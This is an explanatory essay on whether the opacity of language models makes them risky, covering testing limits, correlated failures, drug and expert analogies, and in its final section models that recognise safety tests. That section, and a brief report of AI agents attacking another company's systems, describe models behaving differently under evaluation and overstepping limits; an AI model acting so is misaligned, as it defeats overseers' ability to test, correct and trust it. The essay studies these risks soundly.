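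Opacity is a risk factor, and Amodei argues that it also makes the size of the danger hard to know. When he wrote, he knew of no solid evidence that models in real use sought power or deceived people to get it. This didn't reassure him much, because nobody could look inside a model to check for such a tendency. He had some sympathy both with people who found the theoretical case for danger compelling and with people who found it laughable.

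He mentions that opacity also reduces exposure to models' mistakes in some places. Many banks and operators of safety-critical equipment don't use a model because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes.

The second premise is the doubtful one, because people often make predictions without knowing the mechanism. Banks, for example, predicted how often their cheque-reading machines would make mistakes by counting errors in a sample. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, defends a strong version of the premise with an imaginary program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests. Worden argues that this shows only that it works in those 120 cases, because no theory of the program connects them to any others.

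If the testers picked the 120 cases at random from the sums people actually give the program, and it got them all right, they can be 95 percent confident that it gets fewer than about 2.5 percent of such sums wrong, even without understanding the table. This holds only if future sums resemble past ones, and it falls far short of ruling out errors. To show with the same confidence that the program fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

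Engineers usually design dangers out of a system. Worden's example is a steam locomotive, which runs on rails, so nobody has to test how it behaves in streets or on beaches. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Tests such as firing birds at an engine are only part of the case for an aircraft's safety. Developers of language models can restrict what a model has access to, but they can't yet make most decisions of this kind about its internal workings.

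Amodei's second premise is therefore true of rare behaviour and new situations, but not of common behaviour in familiar ones. That is enough to support his conclusion where a single failure could be catastrophic, but it doesn't show that a clinic would be wrong to let a model sort messages that a nurse will read within the hour.

### Is this ignorance new?

Amodei's first footnote makes it hard to accept his claim that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He compares training a model to growing a plant, where people choose the species, the water and the trellis but can't predict the exact shape. The footnote lists other systems people understand in principle but not in detail, including snowflakes, brain development and economies. Farmers have depended on plants for about ten thousand years, and nobody can avoid depending on an economy.

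History supports the claim even less. The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes knowing how to do something, as in a recipe, from knowing why it works. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), which summarises the research that won that year's economics prize, reports his finding that innovation before the Industrial Revolution relied mainly on recipes: "People knew that something worked, but not why." If he is right, most technology was unexplained until about two hundred years ago.

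Less is new here than Amodei claims. The new part is that the makers of a language model have every number in the finished product and still can't explain it, and that the product does work that used to require a person's judgement. Farmers had thousands of harvests to learn what wheat does, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. Language models can also take actions, such as sending emails. Amodei's argument doesn't depend on this ignorance being unprecedented.

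### Answers without explanations as a debt

Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, compares using unexplained answers to borrowing money. People get the benefit at once and tell themselves they will find the explanation later. He calls the backlog of missing explanations intellectual debt, and thinks some of it is well worth taking on. But he argues that unexplained answers cause problems later, and that these problems will grow because machine learning produces such answers much faster than anyone can explain them. He gives three reasons to expect these problems.

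One reason is that a system no one can explain has weaknesses no one knows about, as adversarial examples showed in image networks. A long run of correct answers can make this worse, because people come to trust the system, build it into larger ones and stop paying the staff who used to do the same work. When one of these weaknesses causes an error, no one is left to notice. Opacity is therefore a risk factor, but only if people relax their checks, and a company that knew it didn't understand its system could keep the staff.

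Another reason is that unexplained systems will affect one another. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that a used book about flies was on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. Two sellers were using programs to set their prices. One always charged 99.83 percent of the other's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other always charged 127.059 percent of the first one's price, probably because that seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy one if an order came in. Each round of adjustments therefore raised the price by about 26.8 percent, enough to take a $50 book past $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

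The story is a poor example of opacity because both rules were very simple, but it shows that systems can interact badly even when anyone could explain each of them. Eisen found the cause by watching the prices for a few days and doing some division. If each seller had used a neural network to set prices, he would have seen the same absurd result and had no rule to recover. Testing every combination beforehand isn't practical either, since twenty systems form 190 pairs and over a million possible groups. In such cases, opacity makes bad interactions harder to diagnose, and it makes estimates unreliable because testing each system alone shows little about what they will do together.

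Zittrain's most far-reaching worry is that research will drift from theory towards answers. Companies own much of the data and may be satisfied with a prediction that works. If public funding follows, universities will have less reason to look for explanations. Mokyr's history gives this some support. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventions such as the windmill and the printing press had no noticeable effect on long-run growth, and he thinks this is because people find it hard to build on something when they don't know why it works. Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor, found that far fewer mothers died in childbirth if medical staff washed their hands, but he couldn't say why. The Nobel Prize summary suggests that his ideas might have had an earlier impact if he could have shown that washing kills bacteria.

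Zittrain comes closest to saying that ignorance harms people directly when he argues that a society that stops looking for explanations loses something even if none of its systems fails. He adds that people can notice when a theory stops fitting the facts, but that without a theory they can't tell what they don't know. His argument assumes that people who have answers will stop wanting explanations, which is doubtful. Unexplained success can also attract researchers, as it did with the steam engine and batch normalisation. According to the same summary, Mokyr's account suggests that AI could strengthen the exchange between recipes and explanations and so speed up the growth of knowledge.

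### Learning from failure

Engineers have made many machines safer by investigating their failures. Aircraft, for example, carry recorders so that investigators can trace a crash to its cause. Schliesser argues that language models weaken this way of learning. When an organisation has built a language model into its work and something goes wrong, investigators may be able to show that the model's output contributed, but they may not be able to say with confidence which instructions or internal states produced it. People then learn less from the failure, and similar failures become more likely.

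George Smith, a philosopher who also specialized in turbine failures, observed that air crash investigators don't always need to prove that a factor caused a crash before recommending safeguards against it. It can be enough that they can't rule it out. This rule is practical for aircraft because investigators know what each part does and can rule most of them out. With a language model, investigators can rule out very little, so under the same rule they would have to guard against nearly everything.

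Schliesser regards this as a familiar kind of problem. Governments and companies have always run processes that no one person can oversee, and they rely on auditors, inspectors and courts to cope. He expects language models to make the problem worse, because organisations will use them to replace steps that people could check, and then redesign the rest of the process around them. Meanwhile, the people who could fix the process when it fails may lose the skill to do so.

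A language model is much easier to investigate than an aircraft in one respect, because the same aircraft cannot be crashed twice, while anyone who has kept a model's weights, the input and the record of random choices can repeat its failure many times and change one thing each time. In reply to Schliesser, a reader calling herself SusanC added that testers can explore strange behaviour by constructing similar questions, and can often find the reason for it in the chain of thought.

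Schliesser's claim that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder is too strong. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could read one agent's written reasoning for going ahead. However, the investigators had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

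Reproducing a failure doesn't always teach people something that applies to other cases. If investigators trace a crash to a crack that spreads in a certain alloy, airlines can inspect every part made of that alloy, including parts in aircraft that have never had an accident. But when the clinic traces a mislabelled message to its paragraph about a prescription, it still has to test separately whether paragraphs about insurance or a sick child have the same effect. People can still learn from an opaque model's failures, but each lesson applies more narrowly, which is enough to make opacity a risk factor.

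### Ten thousand organisations and one model

When many organisations rely on the same few models, those organisations can fail at the same time, which usually does more harm than the same number of failures spread over years. One hospital can send its patients to another, but not if both have stopped working. If nobody can explain the model, nobody can find its faults by inspection before they cause failures. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the British financial system, has identified reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk.

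Suppose that 10,000 organisations each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, 100 will fail. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Almost every year will then have between 70 and 130 failures. If every pair of organisations has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation becomes:

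√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 9,999ρ))

The average is still 100, but the spread grows quickly:

| Correlation between each pair | Chance that one organisation fails, given that another has | Standard deviation of yearly failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 315 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 704 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice between any two organisations, yet it makes the spread ten times as large.

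An average correlation of 0.5 would arise if about 7,070 of the organisations used one model and always failed together, while each of the others had its own model. In 99 years out of 100, about 29 organisations would fail. In the remaining year, about 7,100 would. Twenty years of records would have about a four in five chance of missing the bad year, and anyone relying on records that missed it would estimate an average of 29 failures a year instead of 100. Shared failure therefore makes the worst outcome worse and also makes estimates from past records unreliable and usually too low. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that adding more users averages out faults in separate models, but not a fault in a shared model.

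### Do different models fail together?

Organisations could reduce the danger by using different models, if those models failed in different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

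Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that are already wrong are wrong in the same way, so these percentages don't belong in the table above, which concerns whether two organisations fail in the same year. They also simulated how such similarity could affect hiring. Each of 20 firms ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked them at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none, though some of those may have been unsuited to the job. But in a second simulation, in which each firm could hire one person, applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they wanted if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

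Later studies have found similar patterns. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among programs from five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, drew on 38 models from 20 providers and tried to choose groups of five that would disagree more when wrong. The chosen groups gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen at random. Tieman and Markou think the improvement was modest partly because the models differed so little.

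*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a more dramatic result. On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of that correlation comes from how it is measured. Two forecasters who answer "50 percent" to every question will have perfectly correlated errors, because they are always too high or too low on the same questions.

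Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make the more general objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that some questions are hard. Take two models that each get 70 percent of questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9 percent. But suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 90 percent of those right, while the other half are hard and each gets 50 percent right. Both will then be wrong on 13 percent of all questions, even if the models have nothing in common. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in data like that of Kim and colleagues, most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

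Jo and colleagues then found a problem with their correction for question difficulty. They had to estimate how hard a question was from how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the correction will remove the correlation it was meant to detect. OpenAI's models seemed almost unrelated when compared only with each other, but the correlation appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They conclude that the data can't settle which explanation is right.

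If 7,100 organisations fail on the same day, the damage is the same whether their models shared a fault or met a case that was hard for every model. But the cause affects the remedy, because switching to another model helps only if that model would have handled the same case correctly.

### Opacity or concentration?

Failures coincide because systems have something in common, not because they are opaque. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was ordinary software that its engineers could explain, but so many organisations used it that the crash disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. Conversely, 10,000 language models with nothing in common could fail independently even if they were all completely opaque.

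Models from different suppliers can share the same errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared the mistakes that four models from different laboratories made about the world's writing systems. The models overstated and understated the same features, with average correlations above 0.9. The study attributes this to the text that the whole field uses to train its models, since separate choices by four laboratories would probably have led to different mistakes. Breaking up the largest AI companies wouldn't remove errors that come from shared training text.

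Similarity between models can help as well as harm. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable models behaved more alike in a simulated financial market. This made prices more accurate when the models' information was good, but did harm when it was false. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that when the provider of a shared model corrects a defect, every insurer that adopts the new version benefits.

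Opacity makes common faults harder to find and correct. CrowdStrike's engineers could trace the crash to one file and withdraw it. A company whose model has started to misjudge a type of insurance claim may be able to retrain it until the known errors stop, without knowing whether the cause has gone. Opacity also makes it hard for users to tell how exposed they are. An insurer might buy from two vendors for safety and not know that both run on the same underlying model. The vendors could end that secrecy by telling their customers. But if the two models are different and learned from much the same text, the vendors may have nothing to disclose that would show whether the models share faults. The insurer would have to compare their mistakes on many claims, and if every model it compared had the same blind spot, the results would suggest only that some claims are difficult.

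## Do we not already depend on drugs and experts we cannot explain?

Doctors already prescribe many drugs that nobody can fully explain, and courts and hospitals rely on experts who often can't say how they reached a judgement. If this is reasonable, technical opacity alone isn't enough reason to reject a language model. The comparison is strong for a model that does one well-tested job, but weaker for one that people use for almost anything. Language models also lack many of the safeguards that apply to drugs and professionals, and some of those safeguards work only because people know a good deal about how bodies and other people behave.

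### Results without theory

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made an influential version of this argument about machine learning systems that diagnose patients or predict their risks. Critics had said that a doctor shouldn't act on a system's diagnosis unless the system could justify it as an expert would. London thinks this standard suits fields like structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know nearly all the causes that matter, but doctors usually don't have such complete knowledge.

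He borrows Aristotle's distinction between a practitioner who has learned from experience that chicken is healthy but can't say why, and one who knows the theory that lean meat is healthy but doesn't know that chicken is lean. The ideal physician has both kinds of knowledge, but Aristotle thought that people with only experience often did better than people with only theory, because success depends on getting the particular case right.

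London's modern examples are aspirin and lithium. Doctors used aspirin for about 72 years before anyone knew how it worked. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and in 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. London and Zittrain both overstate this gap. London writes that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and Zittrain, who uses aspirin to illustrate intellectual debt, dates the explanation to 1995. That year, other researchers added detail to Vane's explanation by publishing the three-dimensional structure of the enzyme that makes prostaglandins, as it appears once a close relative of aspirin has disabled it.

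Vane's discovery didn't reveal all of aspirin's dangers. About a decade later, American health officials compared children who had Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain and liver, with children who didn't. They found that children who took aspirin for flu or chickenpox were more likely to develop the syndrome. They warned parents, and cases fell sharply.

Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, though it is still uncertain why it works. Lithium is poisonous at doses not far above the useful one. But doctors know to watch the level of lithium in the blood, and they use regular tests to decide when to reduce the dose.

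### Theories that harmed patients

London also argues that a plausible explanation can do more harm than no explanation. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and nearby lymph nodes. They believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was wrong.

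Later, doctors gave some women with advanced breast cancer such large doses of chemotherapy that the drugs destroyed their bone marrow, then replaced it with marrow taken from the same patient beforehand. Because chemotherapy kills cancer cells, the doctors expected larger doses to kill more of them, but trials found that these women lived no longer than those who had ordinary treatment. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

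London concludes that where people know only some of the causes, careful testing is better evidence than an explanation. Suppose 1,000 of the people a hospital screens have a disease. If an opaque model finds 950 of them and a simpler model finds 900, choosing the simpler one leaves 50 more people undiagnosed. He therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", unless there is concrete evidence of benefits that make up for the loss.

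The failed treatments don't fully support London's argument. They show that an explanation is a poor substitute for a trial, but few people who want explanations propose to do without trials. The examples don't settle the question that matters for opaque models, which is whether an explanation adds anything once the trials are over.

London wants regulators to limit each opaque system to the tasks for which trials have shown it to be reliable, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. By that standard, a clinic could use a language model to sort patients' messages if trials had shown that it sorted them reliably, but those trials would not justify letting the model answer the messages.

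### The patients with asthma

People on both sides of this debate cite the same study of pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of data, they assigned the higher risk to the patient who died in 86 percent of pairs where one patient died and the other survived. Logistic regression, a simple method that adds up a weighted score, did so in 77 percent.

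Another of the models produced rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that lowered their risk.

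The researchers saw this pattern in the list of rules, not in the neural network as later accounts often say, and inferred that the network must have learned it from the same data. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthma patients. They rejected the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that no rule had revealed. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

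Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original data sets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a new kind of legible model. It has a graph for each of 46 facts about a patient, such as age or temperature, and a few more for pairs of facts. Each graph gives a number of points. The model adds the points to a starting score and converts the total into a probability:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

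A score of −2.2 means a probability of about 10 percent, which is close to the average. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which by itself raises the probability to about 23 percent. Because the contributions are separate, a doctor who distrusts the graph for asthma can remove or redraw it without changing the others.

The graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive treatment was again the reason. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they believe the neural network of the 1990s had also learned the chest pain pattern. Nobody noticed at the time because the other model had no rule about chest pain. The legible model was also slightly more accurate than two opaque methods they tested on the same patients.

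London argues instead that the original prediction was correct, since it gave patients' risk of dying under the care they usually received, and that the error was to use it to decide who needed that care. Changing the score for asthma wouldn't fully solve the problem, because treatment had affected the other patients' results too. Caruana (2022) accepted much of this in a talk, calling the original model correct for an insurer's purposes but saying that it needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatments.

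London is right about what the error was, but people found it because they could read the rules. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed it, because new asthma patients at the same hospitals would also have gone to intensive care and survived, and the prediction would have looked correct. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have exposed the error, but only after they had sent some asthma patients home. A careful doctor might have foreseen the problem by asking how hospitals had treated the patients in the data, but nobody noticed the pattern for chest pain for about twenty years.

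Researchers found the asthma rule by using a readable model of the same data, without having to look inside the neural network. This method is useful when the data consist of 46 facts about each patient, but it is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can summarise trillions of words of training text in a list of rules.

### Accuracy and patients' health

Another objection to London's argument is that an accurate model may not help patients much. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) points out that a diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor responds to it well. If doctors ignore a third of the warnings from a model that finds 95 of 100 tumours, it will help fewer patients than a model that finds 90 and whose warnings they always act on. The paper also cites a study in which some medical staff wanted a system mainly to point out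 suspicious parts of an image for a pathologist to examine. For that purpose, knowing why the system picked an area could matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

This is a good reason to measure patients' outcomes as well as a model's accuracy. But London asks for trials that do this, and if patients did better with the opaque model in such a trial, the objection would be much weaker.

Choosing a legible model may also not require giving up accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that legible models often perform as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, and the pneumonia study supports this. The choice is starker with language models, because nobody has built a legible model that can write, translate or answer questions nearly as well.

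### Human judgement is opaque too

A doctor's judgement can be as hard to inspect as a neural network. London notes that doctors constantly treat patients who differ from those in clinical trials, and that the basis for their decisions is often unclear. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) extends the point to officials and courts. An applicant's neat clothes may sway a loan officer who sincerely gives another reason for the decision. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search for precedents to support it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Pretrial publicity seems to affect judges about as much as jurors.

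Zerilli and colleagues think that many people therefore hold machines to an unrealistic standard. People want sensible reasons for an official's decision and don't ask what happened in the official's brain. A machine could meet the same standard by reporting how much each factor counted, or which changes would have led to a different result. Zerilli and colleagues would demand more of both people and machines when more is at stake. They answer the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people by saying that a supreme court can too.

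Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, answers that people's reasons shape their later behaviour in a way that a machine's don't. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Those reasons couldn't explain the original choice, but when the same people chose again later, they kept picking the face they had given reasons for. Giving a reason commits people to it, partly because others will criticise them if they act inconsistently. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will find it awkward to hire someone with even less.

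So a stated reason can help others predict what a person will do next, even if it was false at first. But this does little for an applicant whom the manager really rejected for her accent. Peters compares people with systems in which a second program explains an opaque model's decisions but can't influence them. Language models don't quite fit this description, because they write their reasons into the conversation and continue from that text, so a reason can affect later answers. But it won't affect the answer to the next patient unless someone saves the text and supplies it again.

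Sometimes people don't need to know how an expert reached a conclusion, because they can see for themselves that it is right. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) argues that helping people understand why an algorithm's decision is correct matters more than making the algorithm transparent. In the clinic, a nurse who reads that a patient's chest feels tight can confirm that the message is urgent without knowing anything about the model. But if the model marks an urgent message as routine, staff may not read it in time.

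### Trusting a reliable process

Computational reliabilism is a philosophical theory about when people may trust a computation they can't follow. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They built on Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, after a good cup of espresso, the next cup is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable than if the machine is unreliable and the first cup was luck.

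Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists should have reasons for believing it, and they describe four sources of such reasons:

1. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements.
2. They can see whether models with different designs give the same result.
3. They can draw on the record of similar methods, including the failures.
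4. They can consult experts, who judge the assumptions and know roughly what results to expect.

For example, two very different simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy gave very similar predictions of when it would peak. Their estimates of how many people it would affect differed by 5 to 10 percent, and the researchers could trace the difference to one simulation's cruder model of who meets whom.

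*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning, but language models meet its criteria only partly. Engineers can check that the software does its arithmetic correctly, but they have no equations that define a good answer to a worried patient. Agreement between models is weak evidence if they learned from much the same text. A model that its maker replaces within months has only a short track record. Because a model's weights come from training, no expert can go through its assumptions one by one. The evidence that a model is reliable must therefore come mostly from comparing its answers with known ones.

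Even when a model has a good record, a doctor may not know what to do if she disagrees with it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that reliabilism settles such disagreements only if either the model or the doctor is demonstrably more reliable, and that this is rare and hard to establish. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that rigorous science also requires knowing what kinds of errors a model makes and where they come from. If so, reliabilists can't avoid the problem of opacity.

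### What better institutions could fix

Drugs we cannot explain haven't always deserved the trust they now receive. Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. Governments then tightened their rules, and from 1962 American law required companies to prove that a drug worked for its stated use. Today an approved drug has a fixed composition and has usually gone through controlled trials, and doctors and companies report side effects once it is on sale. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that doctors accept drugs with unknown mechanisms because this process is well established, and that machine learning is far from having anything similar.

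Institutions could supply many of the missing safeguards. A regulator could make a company freeze a medical model's weights, state what the model is for, compare it with nurses in a trial and report its mistakes afterwards. Companies choose to replace their models within months, but a clinic could insist on keeping a version that had passed. None of this would require anyone to explain the model. A regulator could also restrict the model to a single task, though this would make a general-purpose model much less useful.

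Regulation alone wouldn't establish how far a trial's results apply to new cases. A trial with a few thousand patients can justify giving a drug to millions because human bodies have so much in common and doctors know many of the differences that matter, such as age, pregnancy and kidney disease. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which messages a language model will treat alike. Even the order of the sentences might matter, as with the clinic's new web form. A language model might also recognise that it is being tested and act differently, which a drug can't do. Larger trials would only partly make up for these differences in how drugs and models work.

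Testing a doctor's competence depends on similar background knowledge. An examiner who asks a few hundred questions can learn a lot about how a candidate will handle thousands of situations, because examiners know which human abilities tend to go together. A nurse who knows that chest pain is urgent when a patient mentions it first will also know it when the patient mentions it last. When people make mistakes, their colleagues can often guess the reason, such as tiredness or two drugs with similar names. People who used the same language model for years could become more familiar with its typical mistakes. Understanding its mechanism could help them anticipate mistakes it hasn't made yet.

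Liability is mostly a matter for institutions. Zerilli and colleagues argue that a machine needs no threat of punishment because it has no selfish motives to restrain. But liability also compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful, and courts can impose it on the people who make or use a model. Yoon and colleagues describe a woman who died after her doctor followed a computer program's recommendation and prescribed two weight-loss drugs that were unsafe for her. A medical expert blamed the doctor. An American court at first ruled for the doctor and the software company, partly because it thought the expert knew too little about programming, but an appeal later succeeded.

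Yoon and colleagues add that the program would have been harder to investigate because the company owned it, whether or not it used AI. A court can order a company to disclose its software, but if that software were a language model, the court still might not find out why the model had recommended those drugs.

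## Can tests, or the model's own explanations, replace knowledge of how it works?

Tests and a model's own explanations can each replace part of the missing knowledge of how it works. If a court wanted to know why a language model had recommended two dangerous drugs, experts could run thousands of similar cases through the model and count the mistakes, or they could ask it for its reasons. Tests measure common mistakes well, but they can't rule out very rare ones, and they mislead if the model acts differently in a test. A model's stated reasons are often useful but sometimes false, and readers can't tell from the text alone whether they are true.

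### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of cases, and testers pick n cases at random. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the testers see no failures, they can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. For 95 percent confidence, the largest value they can't reject is the one that gives a clean record a 5 percent chance:

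(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The figures for Worden's multiplication program come from it, including the three million tests without a failure needed to show a failure rate below one in a million. A single failure in those tests would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in a million.

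Software can send a language model three million requests fairly quickly, but judging the answers takes longer. A nurse who spent a minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Developers therefore often use another model as the grader. If the grader misses one failure in ten at random, testers can make up for it by running about 11 percent more tests. But if it misses a whole class of failures, perhaps because it was trained on much the same text as the model it grades, no number of tests will reveal them.

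If people send a model a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means 1,000 failures a day. That would hardly matter if the failures were clumsy translations, but it would be serious if they were overlooked heart attacks. To show that the model fails less than once a day, testers would need to run three billion tests without a failure.

Aircraft engineers faced this limit long before large language models existed. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how long testing would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a flight lasts ten hours and the software may fail on only one flight in a billion, the average time between failures has to be ten billion hours. Engineers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once,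 they would still wait 114 years. A common proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of the software and use the output that most versions agreed on. Butler and Finelli objected that showing that the versions failed independently would require tests just as long.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a clean record says about the future, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose engineers know only that a program has run for t hours without failing, and they had no reason beforehand to favour one failure rate over another. The chance that it will run for another s hours is then:

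t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. Any stronger claim needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the program works. The test hours are also evidence only about the version tested. When a company changes a model's weights, a strict tester has to start counting again, because nobody can say which behaviour the change did not affect.

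Most uses of language models don't need the reliability of aircraft controls. A few thousand tests could be enough for the clinic, where a nurse soon reads every message. The limit of testing matters for agents that can do serious damage in one step.

### When the tests differ from the use

The rule of three applies only when test cases come from the same source as the cases the model will meet in use. Suppose the clinic tests its model on 3,000 old messages from patients with urgent problems and finds no errors, which puts the error rate below one in 1,000. Then 2 percent of these patients start using the new web form, and the model misfiles one in ten of their messages. The error rate is now at least one in 500, twice the upper limit that the tests seemed to establish.

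The clinic can deal with this by checking a fresh random sample of messages every week. It will find the problem some time after it begins, which may be acceptable. The maker of a general-purpose model has a harder job, because its customers' requests come from thousands of trades and change as people discover new uses.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle partway through a long task. They compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar situations in real use. All six models they studied did worse in the tests. This is good news about those models but not a reason to trust the tests, because the next model could do worse in real use than in the tests, by an unknown amount.

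### Models that recognise a test

Testers also have to assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not they are watching. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had deliberately installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

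Nobody writes such a program into a language model, but models have learned to notice the signs of a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 to 15 percent of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model spoke of tests so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

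Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that a group called Neo Research found the same ability in two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one AISI alignment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated.

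The 96 percent figure comes from a single test, and a model can voice a suspicion that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. Nor does the figure show that Mythos 5.2 can tell a test from real work. For that, we would also need to know how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If that were also 96 percent of the time, the model's suspicion would not be evidence that it was being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied this ability directly in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and found that two Claude models could distinguish tests from real use.

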